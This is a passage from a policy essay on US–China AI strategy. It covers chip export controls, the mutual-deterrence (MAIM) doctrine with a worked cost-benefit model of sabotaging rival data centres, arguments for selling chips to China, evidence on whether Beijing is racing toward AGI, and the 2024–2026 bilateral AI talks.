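Allies have acted together more effectively on chipmaking tools, though slowly. The Dutch government has kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019. The United States restricted a wider range of tools on its own in October 2022. Japan and the Netherlands agreed to similar limits in January 2023, but Japan's took effect only in July and the Dutch limits in September. The Dutch limits therefore came about 11 months after the American ones, a delay nearly as long as the larger lead in the example above, and Chinese factories used the time to stock up. In the third quarter of 2023, China accounted for 46% of ASML's machine sales, although ASML said it was largely filling older orders.

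In December 2024, Washington claimed authority over many more foreign-made chipmaking tools, but exempted Japan and the Netherlands and relied on them to run their own export controls. Differences remain between those controls and Washington's. Anthropic complained in May 2026 that China could still get some older lithography machines and the servicing that keeps them running.

Allies may also ask what they gain by giving up Chinese customers. Anton Leicht, who studies AI policy for middle powers, told 80,000 Hours that most countries without their own frontier models will by default bear AI's risks and get few of its benefits. If he is right, a coalition that offers members only the chance to buy American products may not last.

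### Premises that events can test

The coalition must first have a lead longer than the delay that safety requires. Its leaders must also know roughly how long that lead is, because a government that wrongly thinks it is only weeks ahead will act as if it were. In May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead at several months or more, which might not cover even the six-month delay in the example.

The coalition must also keep denying China chips for years, through changes of government. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both wrote as if the main difficulty would be Chinese determination. By January 2026 Amodei was complaining that American policymakers had largely rejected his proposals, which he blamed on the money to be made from AI.

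Even a long lead over China is of little use if China can steal or copy the leading models. A thief could copy in a day a model that took years to develop. Aschenbrenner warned that American laboratories were giving China their secrets "on a silver platter", and that safety work in the United States would hardly matter if someone else ran a stolen model. China could also train its models on the answers of American ones, which takes longer but doesn't require stealing them.

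Finally, the strategy requires China to accept the coalition's terms eventually. Anthropic expects safety talks to go best when the United States is far ahead. But under Amodei's terms Beijing would give up competing with the democracies, and in January 2026 he favoured helping democracies' intelligence services weaken autocracies from within. If Beijing expected to be at the coalition's mercy within two years, it might prefer to attack the American project while it still could.

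## The case for mutual deterrence

If China would rather attack an American superintelligence project than live under the power of whoever owned it, the United States has a reason not to start one, and the same holds in reverse. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) on this reasoning. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, which prepares training data.

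### Why a rival would not wait

If only one state had superhuman AI scientists and engineers, it could invent weapons faster than others could counter them, perhaps including missile defences good enough to make other countries' nuclear weapons useless. The state could promise to use its AI peacefully, but in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) doubt that an American promise would reassure Russia, for example. Other countries would also be in danger if the state lost control of its AI, so they stand to lose whether the project succeeds or fails.

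Hendrycks and his co-authors worry about an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs do all the work of AI research without people. The first country to get there might turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one before anyone else caught up. They expect its rivals to act before then, even though a gap of a few months might not otherwise seem worth a war.

The first step would be espionage, to find out what the other side is building and where. Next comes covert sabotage, in which hackers or bribed insiders tamper with training so that the finished model performs badly. If that fails, a government could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and after that it could bomb the building, though Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary. The most extreme steps are wider hostilities and threats against targets unrelated to AI.

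They also claim that mutual deterrence already exists, whether or not anyone adopts it as policy. Large data centres stand above ground, where missiles can reach them, and AI companies guard their secrets poorly. Putting a large data centre underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and a rival could sabotage it during construction. They therefore reject an American Manhattan Project for AI, which a congressional advisory commission had recommended four months earlier, arguing that China would see it coming and respond.

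As well as making a prediction, the paper advises governments to agree on the steps of escalation, build data centres far from cities, avoid hardening them against attack, and learn to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. In an appendix, the authors say they are not advocating attacks. But in *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published in TIME, they went beyond prediction and advised the United States to threaten them. They wrote that it must make clear that any rival's destabilising project "will provoke retaliation", and should expand its ability to launch cyberattacks.

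### Nonproliferation and competitiveness

MAIM is one of three parts of the strategy. Another, nonproliferation, is meant to keep terrorists from using AI to make viruses or break into critical systems. Governments would track AI chips much as they track uranium, protect the files that contain the most capable models, and require developers to build in safeguards. Washington and Beijing could both want nonproliferation without trusting each other, since neither gains from an engineered plague.

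Competitiveness means staying strong without trying for a monopoly. The United States would make more of its own AI chips, so that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could not cut off its supply, and would bring AI and drones into its armed forces. Supporters of the entente would agree with much of this. But Hendrycks and colleagues want competition to stop short of a bid for dominance, and a foreign government may have trouble telling the two apart.

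### When sabotage would pay

A government has a reason to sabotage a project when the loss it expects to avoid is greater than the cost of the attack plus the expected cost of retaliation:

s × p × L > C + r × R

Here p is the chance that the project, if left alone, ends in disaster or in a rival dominating the government, and L is the loss if it does. The attack would prevent this with probability s. The attack itself means a loss of C for the government, and with probability r it brings retaliation that does damage R. The figures below are invented, on a scale where domination by a rival is a loss of 100.

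| | Cyberattack | Missile strike |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of domination or disaster (p) | 30% | 30% |
| Loss (L) | 100 | 100 |
| Chance the attack prevents it (s) | 50% | 80% |
| Cost of the attack (C) | 1 | 5 |
| Chance of retaliation (r) | 20% | 50% |
| Damage from retaliation (R) | 20 | 80 |
| **Expected loss avoided** | **15** | **24** |
| **Expected cost** | **5** | **45** |

On these figures, the government would launch the cyberattack but not the missile strike. Better missiles would hardly change this, because even if they were free and certain to work, the strike would avoid a loss of 30 but bring an expected loss of 40 from retaliation. A lower chance of retaliation would matter more, and the strike would be worthwhile if that chance fell to 20%.

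The most important input is p, because it can reverse both decisions and people disagree widely about it. The cyberattack is worthwhile if p is above 10%, and the missile strike if p is above about 56%. An official who doubts that current methods lead to superintelligence might put p at 5% and favour doing nothing. Another, who expects a recursion to give its owner lasting dominance, might put it at 60%, which would make both attacks worthwhile, though the cyberattack would still be a far better option. The leadership could therefore see the same data centre as harmless or intolerable, depending on which official it believes.

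If the leadership believes the second official, and the Americans then improve their computer security until a cyberattack has only a 5% chance of working, hacking is no longer worthwhile but a missile strike still is. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects become very resistant to sabotage, deterrence would rest on missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. This risk also explains the odd-sounding advice to leave data centres exposed.

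In a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that a state which stops its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well carry on and hope. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage would still be useful, because the builder would have to spend money on defences and might avoid the riskiest methods. I think a better answer is that a builder can agree to stop in exchange for its rival stopping too, whereas it gets nothing in return if its data centre is wrecked. But the threat would then be a way to obtain an agreement to stop, and compliance with that agreement would need checking, as with any other.

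### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

Under mutual assured destruction, each side can absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker. The threat is to retaliate for an attack, which is hard to mistake for anything else. Under MAIM, the threat is to attack a rival's research programme before it has harmed anyone. Mazarr says in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to profit from a first strike.

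In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective, including an obvious trigger, warning of the attack, knowledge of who launched it, and retaliation that was almost certain to succeed. They think AI lacks, or may lack, most of these.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference but deny that it matters. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which are preventive and don't depend on Iran attacking first. Sabotage can also discourage a builder who never learns who did it. But this is hard to reconcile with their claim that early, limited attacks would show the builder it had crossed a line, because a builder who can't identify the attacker doesn't know whose line it was.

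They also argue that MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence, has to hold only for some years, until governments can move to a system with proper verification.

### Red lines and what spies can see

Hendrycks's main example of a red line is a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. David Abecassis objects in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this is about the last point at which anyone could react. Automation also increases gradually, so a builder could advance in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Forbidding only work on automated research would not help much, because a model that is better at programming will usually be better at AI research too.

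Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can work without an exact red line. No rival has brought down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although Washington has never said exactly what would bring a nuclear response. Unlike someone attacking a power grid, though, an AI developer could cross a red line by accident, because it may not know how capable its next model will be until after training.

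Foreign governments would know even less. They can count chips and data centres, but Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), points out that better algorithms leave fewer traces. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations. Arnold writes that American spies might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake it for a superintelligence project, or they might miss a new design that mattered far more than the chips.

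Inspections would reduce these errors, and Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis calls this circular. A government can't credibly threaten to attack when a line is crossed if it needs inspections to know that this has happened. It could threaten to attack targets it can already see, such as ordinary data centres or other industries, but that would be a much more aggressive policy than the one Hendrycks and colleagues propose.

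### Whether sabotage would stop the work

Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so after tampering they can return to an earlier version. Destroying hardware does more damage, but according to Abecassis, even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises he has seen, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, and both sides continued, but more slowly. He admits the sample is limited.

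Sabotage is harder if developers can train a model across many sites, because an attacker has to find and hit all or most of them. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues already doubt that either country could strike hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier training still needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in huge, hot buildings, and that protecting or scattering it would slow the builder down. They seem right about the near term. A defender of the paper, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, suggested that states might later agree to keep their chips in large sites so that each state remained vulnerable. Such an agreement would need many of the same inspections as a treaty.

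Sabotage might be enough even if it only delays a rival. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* counts Chinese sabotage as a success if it sets American AI back by at least six months. A delay of that length could let a country four months behind catch up, but a country two years behind would still be exposed and would have to attack again.

### Fast takeoff and early strikes

Deterrence depends on a rival having time to notice a recursion and respond. Abecassis notes that some people think a recursion could produce superintelligence in days or weeks, which would be too fast. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months to years. If those projections are wrong, they would have governments choose an earlier red line. Abecassis would put it at chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, which other countries can monitor more easily. MIRI's draft treaty limits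 chips for much the same reason.

MAIM also suits a slow takeoff poorly. If capabilities rise steadily and China can copy or steal each advance, the United States never gets a decisive lead, and Beijing has little reason to risk a war. MAIM therefore fits best when takeoff is fast enough to frighten a rival but still leaves it time to act.

The RAND critics worry most that uncertainty about timing would make both sides too quick to attack, creating "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror." In Arnold's scenario, each government suspects that if it seems close to superintelligence, the other will attack, so it considers attacking first. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that this is dangerous but blame the race itself. They argue that poor information and sudden advances would push states towards preventive war even if nobody had proposed MAIM, and that agreed steps of escalation would at least give states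 options short of war.

Whether this reply succeeds depends on what governments would do without the doctrine. Rules for attacking are an improvement if governments would attack anyway, but if they would otherwise do nothing, the doctrine gives them a new reason to start a war. Mazarr thinks they would mostly do nothing, because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no country can suddenly dominate. He wants Washington and Beijing to promise not to attack each other's AI, while the United States hides, scatters and defends its data centres. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to make American AI harder to disrupt, the opposite of what MAIM requires. Their plan would not limit the pace of AI development, so it offers little protection if the main danger is a system nobody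 can control.

### Four premises of deterrence

Mutual deterrence first requires states to find a rival's bid for superintelligence intolerable. Delaney thinks there is about a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence. One reason for doubt is that nuclear weapons might still protect China. Even a very capable attacker could miss dozens of warheads, and Beijing can keep its nuclear command systems off any network. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, treats the idea that a rival's superintelligence could invite a disarming strike as hype.

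They must also see the bid in time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says a stable regime would need both sides to have enough visibility and enough capacity for sabotage. Arnold thinks American laboratories are easier to infiltrate than Chinese ones, so Beijing may be able to watch an American project more closely than Washington can watch a Chinese one. If so, deterrence would restrain the United States more than China.

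The third premise is that they can disable the project, or delay it long enough to matter. This is most plausible while training depends on a few large sites and a fragile supply of chips. It becomes less plausible as developers spread their computing across more sites or improve their security.

Finally, the threat must be credible without leading to uncontrolled escalation. Delaney gives a 60% chance that China, if it expected to be disempowered, would carry out sabotage serious enough to cause the six-month delay, and a further 60% chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these by his 70% estimate gives the whole sequence a chance of about 25%, well below what would make it the default outcome. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.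 In the worked example, including a 5% chance of a nuclear reply, with a loss of 200, would raise the attacker's expected loss from 5 to 15, and the cyberattack would no longer be worth launching.

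## Two views that reject all three strategies

Supporters of a treaty, an entente or mutual deterrence all think that the prospect of superintelligence should determine American policy towards China. Senior officials in the second Trump administration disagree. They and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, have treated AI mainly as a market in which China should buy American products. Several scholars of Chinese policy go further and deny that Beijing is racing to build superintelligence. Both groups usually talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI), the stage just before superintelligence, when AI could do most intellectual work as well as people can.

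### The argument for selling

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said that winning the AI race means "the world runs on the American technology stack", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. A stack is the set of products, from chips to software, that a developer builds on. If that is the goal, the United States gains by selling chips in China, as long as they are not too advanced. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC in July 2025 that Nvidia would offer China only its "fourth best" chip. The aim, in remarks Quartz reported, was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack" and to "keep one step ahead of what they can build".

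One part of the argument is that developers who use Nvidia's chips write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's own programming system, and have to redo some of that work if they change supplier. The other part is that Huawei has less to spend on its next chip when customers buy from Nvidia instead. Sacks said in remarks carried by The Daily Wire that Huawei would like to see American chips banned in China, and that "if we can take share away from Huawei with a less current chip", Washington should consider it. He added that the United States needs some things from China and has to offer something in return.

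Huang thinks the export controls have already helped Huawei in this way. In May 2025 he called them "a failure" and said they had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to move faster, according to Arab News' *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a ‘failure’*. He told Axios (2025) and other reporters that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. By October he said it was zero, according to Fortune (2025), and argued that about half the world's AI researchers are in China and should be building on American technology.

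Nvidia had a lot of money at stake, since Huang valued China's data-centre market at $50 billion for 2025. His figure of zero also can't be right for the whole of that year. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution fellow who testified to a House committee in April, cited an industry estimate that Chinese chips made up 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, which leaves 59% for foreign ones. But Nvidia alone had held at least 90% before 2023, so Huang is right that its position collapsed.

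### Buying while building

The best reply is that China can buy American chips for as long as it needs them and build substitutes in the meantime. Beijing's drive for a complete chip industry began before the controls. Chan agrees with Huang that American restrictions, starting with those of the first Trump administration, greatly sped it up. But Beijing wouldn't necessarily slow down again if Washington eased them, because a country that has lost its supplier once has good reason to expect to lose it again. Chan reported that Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its newest Ascend chips in 2026, and that the new design works better with software written for Nvidia's CUDA platform. This makes it easier for developers to leave Nvidia, however long they have used its chips.

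The argument about Huawei's revenue has a further problem. Chan says China's main bottleneck is the capacity of its most advanced factories. If Huawei can sell every chip those factories make, Nvidia takes few customers from it. Suppose Chinese buyers want D chips a year, Chinese factories can make K, and Nvidia sells N of similar quality. If buyers prefer Nvidia's chips, Chinese chipmakers lose

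lost sales = K + N − D

or nothing, if the result is negative. With invented figures of three million for D and one million for K, Nvidia could sell two million chips without costing Huawei a single sale, though the competition might lower Huawei's prices. China would meanwhile have three times as many new chips as it could make, which is what the entente is supposed to prevent. If Chinese factories later made 2.5 million a year, the same Nvidia sales would displace 1.5 million Chinese chips. The argument for selling therefore improves as China's industry grows, but by then Beijing has more to protect and can more easily do without Nvidia.

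In July 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which deals with competition with China, objected to sales of Nvidia's H20 because the chip significantly outperformed anything Chinese companies could make. In August it proposed a compromise in which the US would sell China only chips slightly better than those China could produce in commercial quantities, and would hold China's total computing power to 10% of America's. By the formula given earlier for the entente, a tenfold advantage is worth a lead of about 20 months if effective compute grows fourfold a year. But Washington can't cap what Chinese factories make, and as their output grew, it would use up the 10% and leave no room for American sales.

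The Trump administration adopted much of the case for selling when it let Nvidia resume exports to China, but Beijing's response weakened that case. In September 2025 Beijing told Chinese companies to stop buying certain Nvidia chips. According to a Financial Times report summarised by Tom's Hardware, Chinese leaders had found Lutnick's "addicted" remark insulting, and it had strengthened their push for domestic chips. Sacks wrote in a post quoted by Webull that "China is not desperate for our chips", and argued that this was a reason to export faster. In December, days after Trump agreed to sales of the more powerful H200, Sacks said "They're rejecting our chips" (Bloomberg Government, *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says*, 2025). He explained that "they want semiconductor independence" (Advisor Perspectives, 2025).

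This is strong evidence against Lutnick's version of the argument, in which Washington controls China's dependence by choosing which chip to offer, because it shows that China can refuse the offer. It is weaker evidence against Huang's claim about the past, because he can say that the controls caused the refusal. But if he takes Chinese purchases as evidence that selling works and refusals as evidence that the controls backfired, nothing China does can count against his claim.

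A fairer test would need Chinese companies to be free to choose. If they bought Nvidia's chips in large numbers for several years, the case for selling would look good if Huawei's output and market share stalled, and would have failed if Chinese production kept climbing. In November 2026, Bessent said Chinese firms were ordering few of the chips they were allowed to buy, which suggests that nobody has yet run this test.

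People who favour selling chips to China reject the entente strategy's premise that withholding them gains a lead worth having. They also tend to doubt that AGI is near. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", according to Transformer. If he is right, neither government has much reason to fear superintelligence or to sabotage the other's data centres. Sales might still help a treaty, though, because inspectors could trace more of China's chips through Nvidia's records if China kept buying from the company.

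### AI Plus and the missing race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". They say that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubt AGI is imminent, and that China's leaders have not made AGI a national target. In a paper that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length, Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a US–China race for global dominance largely "a fiction". He thinks the real race to AGI is among companies based mostly in the United States.

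Their main evidence is "AI Plus", the Chinese government's programme for putting AI to use in factories, hospitals, schools, laboratories and public services. Transformer says the programme doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and resembles "Internet Plus", a 2015 plan to spread internet services through the economy. China's five-year plan of March 2026 mentions general AI, but only promises to "explore development paths" towards it. The Chinese term can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. The Communist Party's Politburo used the term in 2023, and the Party's newspaper later explained it as AI that can do many tasks, according to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate between a believer in the race and a sceptic.

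The Transformer article draws on a paper its author is writing with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it adds little independent support. Chan's work adds more. He told Congress that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI", and describes several other races China is in. Chinese developers try to get more from each chip, for instance by building models that use only part of their network for each word. They give models away so that people everywhere will build on them. They also put AI into cars, drones and robots, where China's manufacturers have an advantage. One of these manufacturers, Unitree, said it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

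Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has a theory of why such a plan might make sense. *The Innovation Fallacy* (Ding 2024) argues that spreading a technology matters more to the US–China contest than inventing it. The benefits of a general-purpose technology such as electricity come as a whole economy learns to use it. In an interview reposted in Climateer Investing's *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding describes a "diffusion marathon" lasting decades. On this theory, a lead of several months in the best model matters little.

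But Ding does not think China is good at diffusion. *China's AI Implementation Gap* (Ding 2024) points to the country's limited adoption of earlier information technologies. A later comparison in DigiChina's *Forum* fits this, putting cloud use at about 28% in China and 60% in the United States. AI Plus may therefore be meant to fix a weakness as much as to build on a strength. Ding's theory also depends on AI resembling electricity, but Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks expect AI to take over the research that improves it, which electricity could not do. If they are right, a lead of a few months could matter a great deal.

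Ó hÉigeartaigh and his allies also warn that talk of a race could start one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says China may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race takes hold. It adds that the United States has not raced consistently either, since it agreed to sell China the H200. Transformer reports an example of the harm such talk can do. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said the American AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. One remark is weak evidence, but governments do react to what rivals say about them.

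American companies have an interest in describing AI as a race with China, because they use the race to argue against regulation and for public money. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", and one official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. The companies' interest is a reason to distrust their account of China, but finding out what Beijing wants requires looking at China itself.

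### What Chinese companies say and what the state funds

Several of China's leading developers say openly that they want AGI. ChinaTalk quotes DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng saying "Our destination is AGI" and Alibaba head Eddie Wu calling it his company's ultimate goal. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI described it as the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years.

The state has also committed large sums. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, in AI financing over five years. The third round of the national chip fund came to $47 billion. CSET found that networks of computing centres in Wuhan were expected to reach a combined 30 exaflops, or 30 million trillion operations a second, in 2025. If that figure counts 16-bit operations, it equals the computing power of about 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

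ChinaTalk's sceptic answers that the bank's money is only $28 billion a year and also covers robots, drones and new materials. Chan notes that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned about $53 billion over three years. China's chips are scattered among many centres, some of them underused, whereas a developer trying to train the largest possible model would want them together. ChinaTalk judged in April 2025 that the sceptic had the better case, especially about the government.

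CSET disagrees with part of this, saying that China pursues both AGI and everyday uses of AI, with state support for several routes to AGI. Some leading Chinese scientists think AI will become general by acting in the physical world and learning from it. If they are right, the robots that Chan counts as an alternative to AGI could be a way of reaching it. CSET makes a good case that the Chinese state wants AGI eventually, but this doesn't show that China is hurrying to get it first.

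Beijing's treatment of the H200 is better evidence of whether China is rushing to build AGI. Chan's Brookings article *China is running multiple AI races* says Beijing limited imports of the chip to favour Chinese chipmakers, even though Chinese developers were short of computing power. A government that expected AGI within two or three years, and thought the winner would dominate the world, would probably have taken every H200 it could get. The import limits that counted against Sacks's argument therefore support Ó hÉigeartaigh's. They are weaker evidence about the longer term, because a government that expected AGI in the late 2030s might also prefer to build its own chip industry first.

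China's shortage of chips makes the rest of the record harder to interpret, because a country that can't race may look like one that doesn't want to. Chan attributes China's approach to both necessity and policy. The no-race view would gain most if China had plenty of good chips and still spread them among factories and hospitals. It would be much weaker if the state gathered 100,000 or more of them for one or two developers and officials began to speak of AGI as a deadline. ChinaTalk named two similar signals, a drastic centralisation of resources and a change of tone.

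There were some signs of change in 2026, though none comes close to that. The new five-year plan gives central planners more say over where data centres go, which DigiChina interprets as an attempt to stop local officials wasting money. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) mentions public reports that Beijing was considering limits on exports of advanced Chinese models, although the developers Asia Society spoke to said they felt no pressure to stop publishing theirs. Such limits would suggest that the government cares about more than adoption.

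If China is not racing, Amodei is probably wrong that it would keep going if the democracies stopped. Aschenbrenner's version of the entente is harder to dismiss, because he expected the Communist Party to start taking AGI seriously later. China's intent may also matter less than its ability. Chan estimates that the best Chinese models are several months or more behind American ones, and a company such as DeepSeek could build something dangerous without orders from Beijing.

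The consequences for a treaty are mixed. China would give up little by promising not to build superintelligence, but a leadership that doubts superintelligence is coming has little reason to let American inspectors into its data centres to prevent it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke see strong interest in China in cooperating on AI's risks, which could lead to agreements much more limited than a halt. China's doubts weaken the case for deterrence most, because deterrence requires Beijing to watch for an American attempt to build superintelligence and to find it intolerable. Leaders who think of AI as a technology like electricity would be unlikely to risk a war over an American data centre.

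## Official talks on AI, from Geneva in 2024 to Shenzhen in 2026

A treaty on superintelligence would require the United States and China to negotiate about AI while they compete over it. So far, their officials have mainly discussed AI's risks, in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026. The second session led to a promise to hold further talks and set up a line for reporting serious incidents. Neither government has publicly offered to limit its own AI in return for limits on the other's.

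### One meeting in Geneva

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI when they met at Woodside, California, in November 2023. Relations had been bad since February, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, and both leaders wanted something to agree on. Talks about AI were an easy choice because they committed neither country to anything.

Officials took six months to arrange the first meeting, on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, who both worked on technology policy, led the American side. Yang Tao, who ran the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. He brought officials from the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator.

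The two delegations had different aims. American officials said beforehand that they would not discuss joint research or negotiate over export controls. They wanted to explain which risks worried them, hear the Chinese view, and complain about how China used AI. The Chinese wanted to complain about the export controls and argue that the United Nations should take the lead in governing AI.

Each government then published its own account, and both called the discussion constructive. The White House said it had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while Beijing said it had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI. These accounts don't contradict each other. Each government wanted credit for making its complaint, and the meeting had produced no joint decision to report.

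### Why no second round followed

Beijing wanted to discuss chip controls and Washington refused, so China had little to gain from further talks. Washington also added to China's grievances. A week before the Geneva meeting, the Commerce Department revoked some companies' licences to sell chips to Huawei, and on the day of the meeting Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese semiconductors and electric cars.

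China sometimes withholds talks on one subject to protest about another. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. But it never announced a similar suspension of AI talks. When Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, visited Beijing that August, China's account of the visit still listed a second round of AI talks among the planned meetings.

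The delegations were also badly matched, because the American technology specialists faced a diplomat whose main job was managing relations with the United States. This probably made the Geneva talks less useful, but it does not explain well why there was no second meeting. Either government could have sent different people, and the officials who revived the talks in 2026 specialised in trade and finance.

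The American election explains more, because after Biden left the race in July 2024, Beijing couldn't know whether the next president would honour any agreement it made with him. China was probably in no hurry because of the chip dispute, and then decided to wait because of the election. The talks ended after the change of administration because the new government didn't want to continue them.

### From Busan to New York

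Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had not come to talk about AI safety. A trade war then dominated US relations with China, and by April each country was charging tariffs of more than 100% on most of the other's goods. In May Bessent and He Lifeng met, again in Geneva, to lower the tariffs, and they set up regular trade consultations that later included AI.

Xi raised AI again when he met Trump at Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. He proposed it as an area where the two countries could work together, along with illegal immigration, telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases. The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’* (2025) noted that the White House's response was unclear. The two leaders did bargain over other technology. China paused its latest limits on rare-earth exports for a year, and the United States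 paused an expansion of its export control list.

The Beijing summit of May 2026 created a Board of Trade to manage tariff cuts. The Straits Times credits the Beijing and Washington summits together with improving communication on AI risks, but the text that set up a dialogue dates from September. In June, Bessent was still stressing competition, as Seth (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post article *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. By 7 September, the press was reporting that AI talks might be only weeks away. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman would say only that the two sides were in communication, according to 邵 and 冯 (2026), in *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通*.

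The talks took place in New York on 20 September, during the eighth round of the trade consultations. Xinhua's report, published by China Daily, covered them in one sentence. Four days later the Commerce Ministry called them the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. The two governments had already held AI talks in Geneva in 2024, outside that mechanism. Using the mechanism means that the officials who argue about tariffs and export controls also discuss AI's risks, which is close to the link that Washington refused in 2024.

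### The September texts

The White House published its account of the Washington summit late on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Super intelligence (SI) | AI |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
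| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

The two governments' accounts of the Geneva talks listed different complaints. The new accounts are so alike that officials must have agreed on the wording together, which is real progress. But the wording commits both governments to very little. They could exchange views simply by each reading a prepared statement, and neither text defines an incident or specifies how quickly one side must tell the other about one.

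Officials did most of the work on the channel. Bessent focused on it in New York, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, reports that American officials had announced the channel before the leaders met.

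Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account run by China's state broadcaster, reported that someone on the Chinese negotiating side blamed lack of time for the missing details and said November's session would deal with them. In the same post, which appears in Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the account suggested that the two governments first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how fast, with what information, and what should happen to a government that failed to report one. The account also suggested giving other countries a voice. These were its own suggestions, but the one about failures to report goes well beyond exchanging views.

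That weekend, however, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He also argued against sharing its technology, telling reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News. Xi had said in Washington that the two leading AI powers had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control, according to Business Today's *Trump Xi meet*.

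### Shenzhen and the exchange promised for November

On 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said it should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, which neither September text had mentioned. Sharing these methods could be useful groundwork for any agreement on dangerous models, which would need a common way of recognising them. Bessent also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

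Four days earlier, Bessent, He and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, had spoken by video. The Chinese account of the call, published by China National Radio, recorded "serious concern" about recent American restrictions and didn't mention AI.

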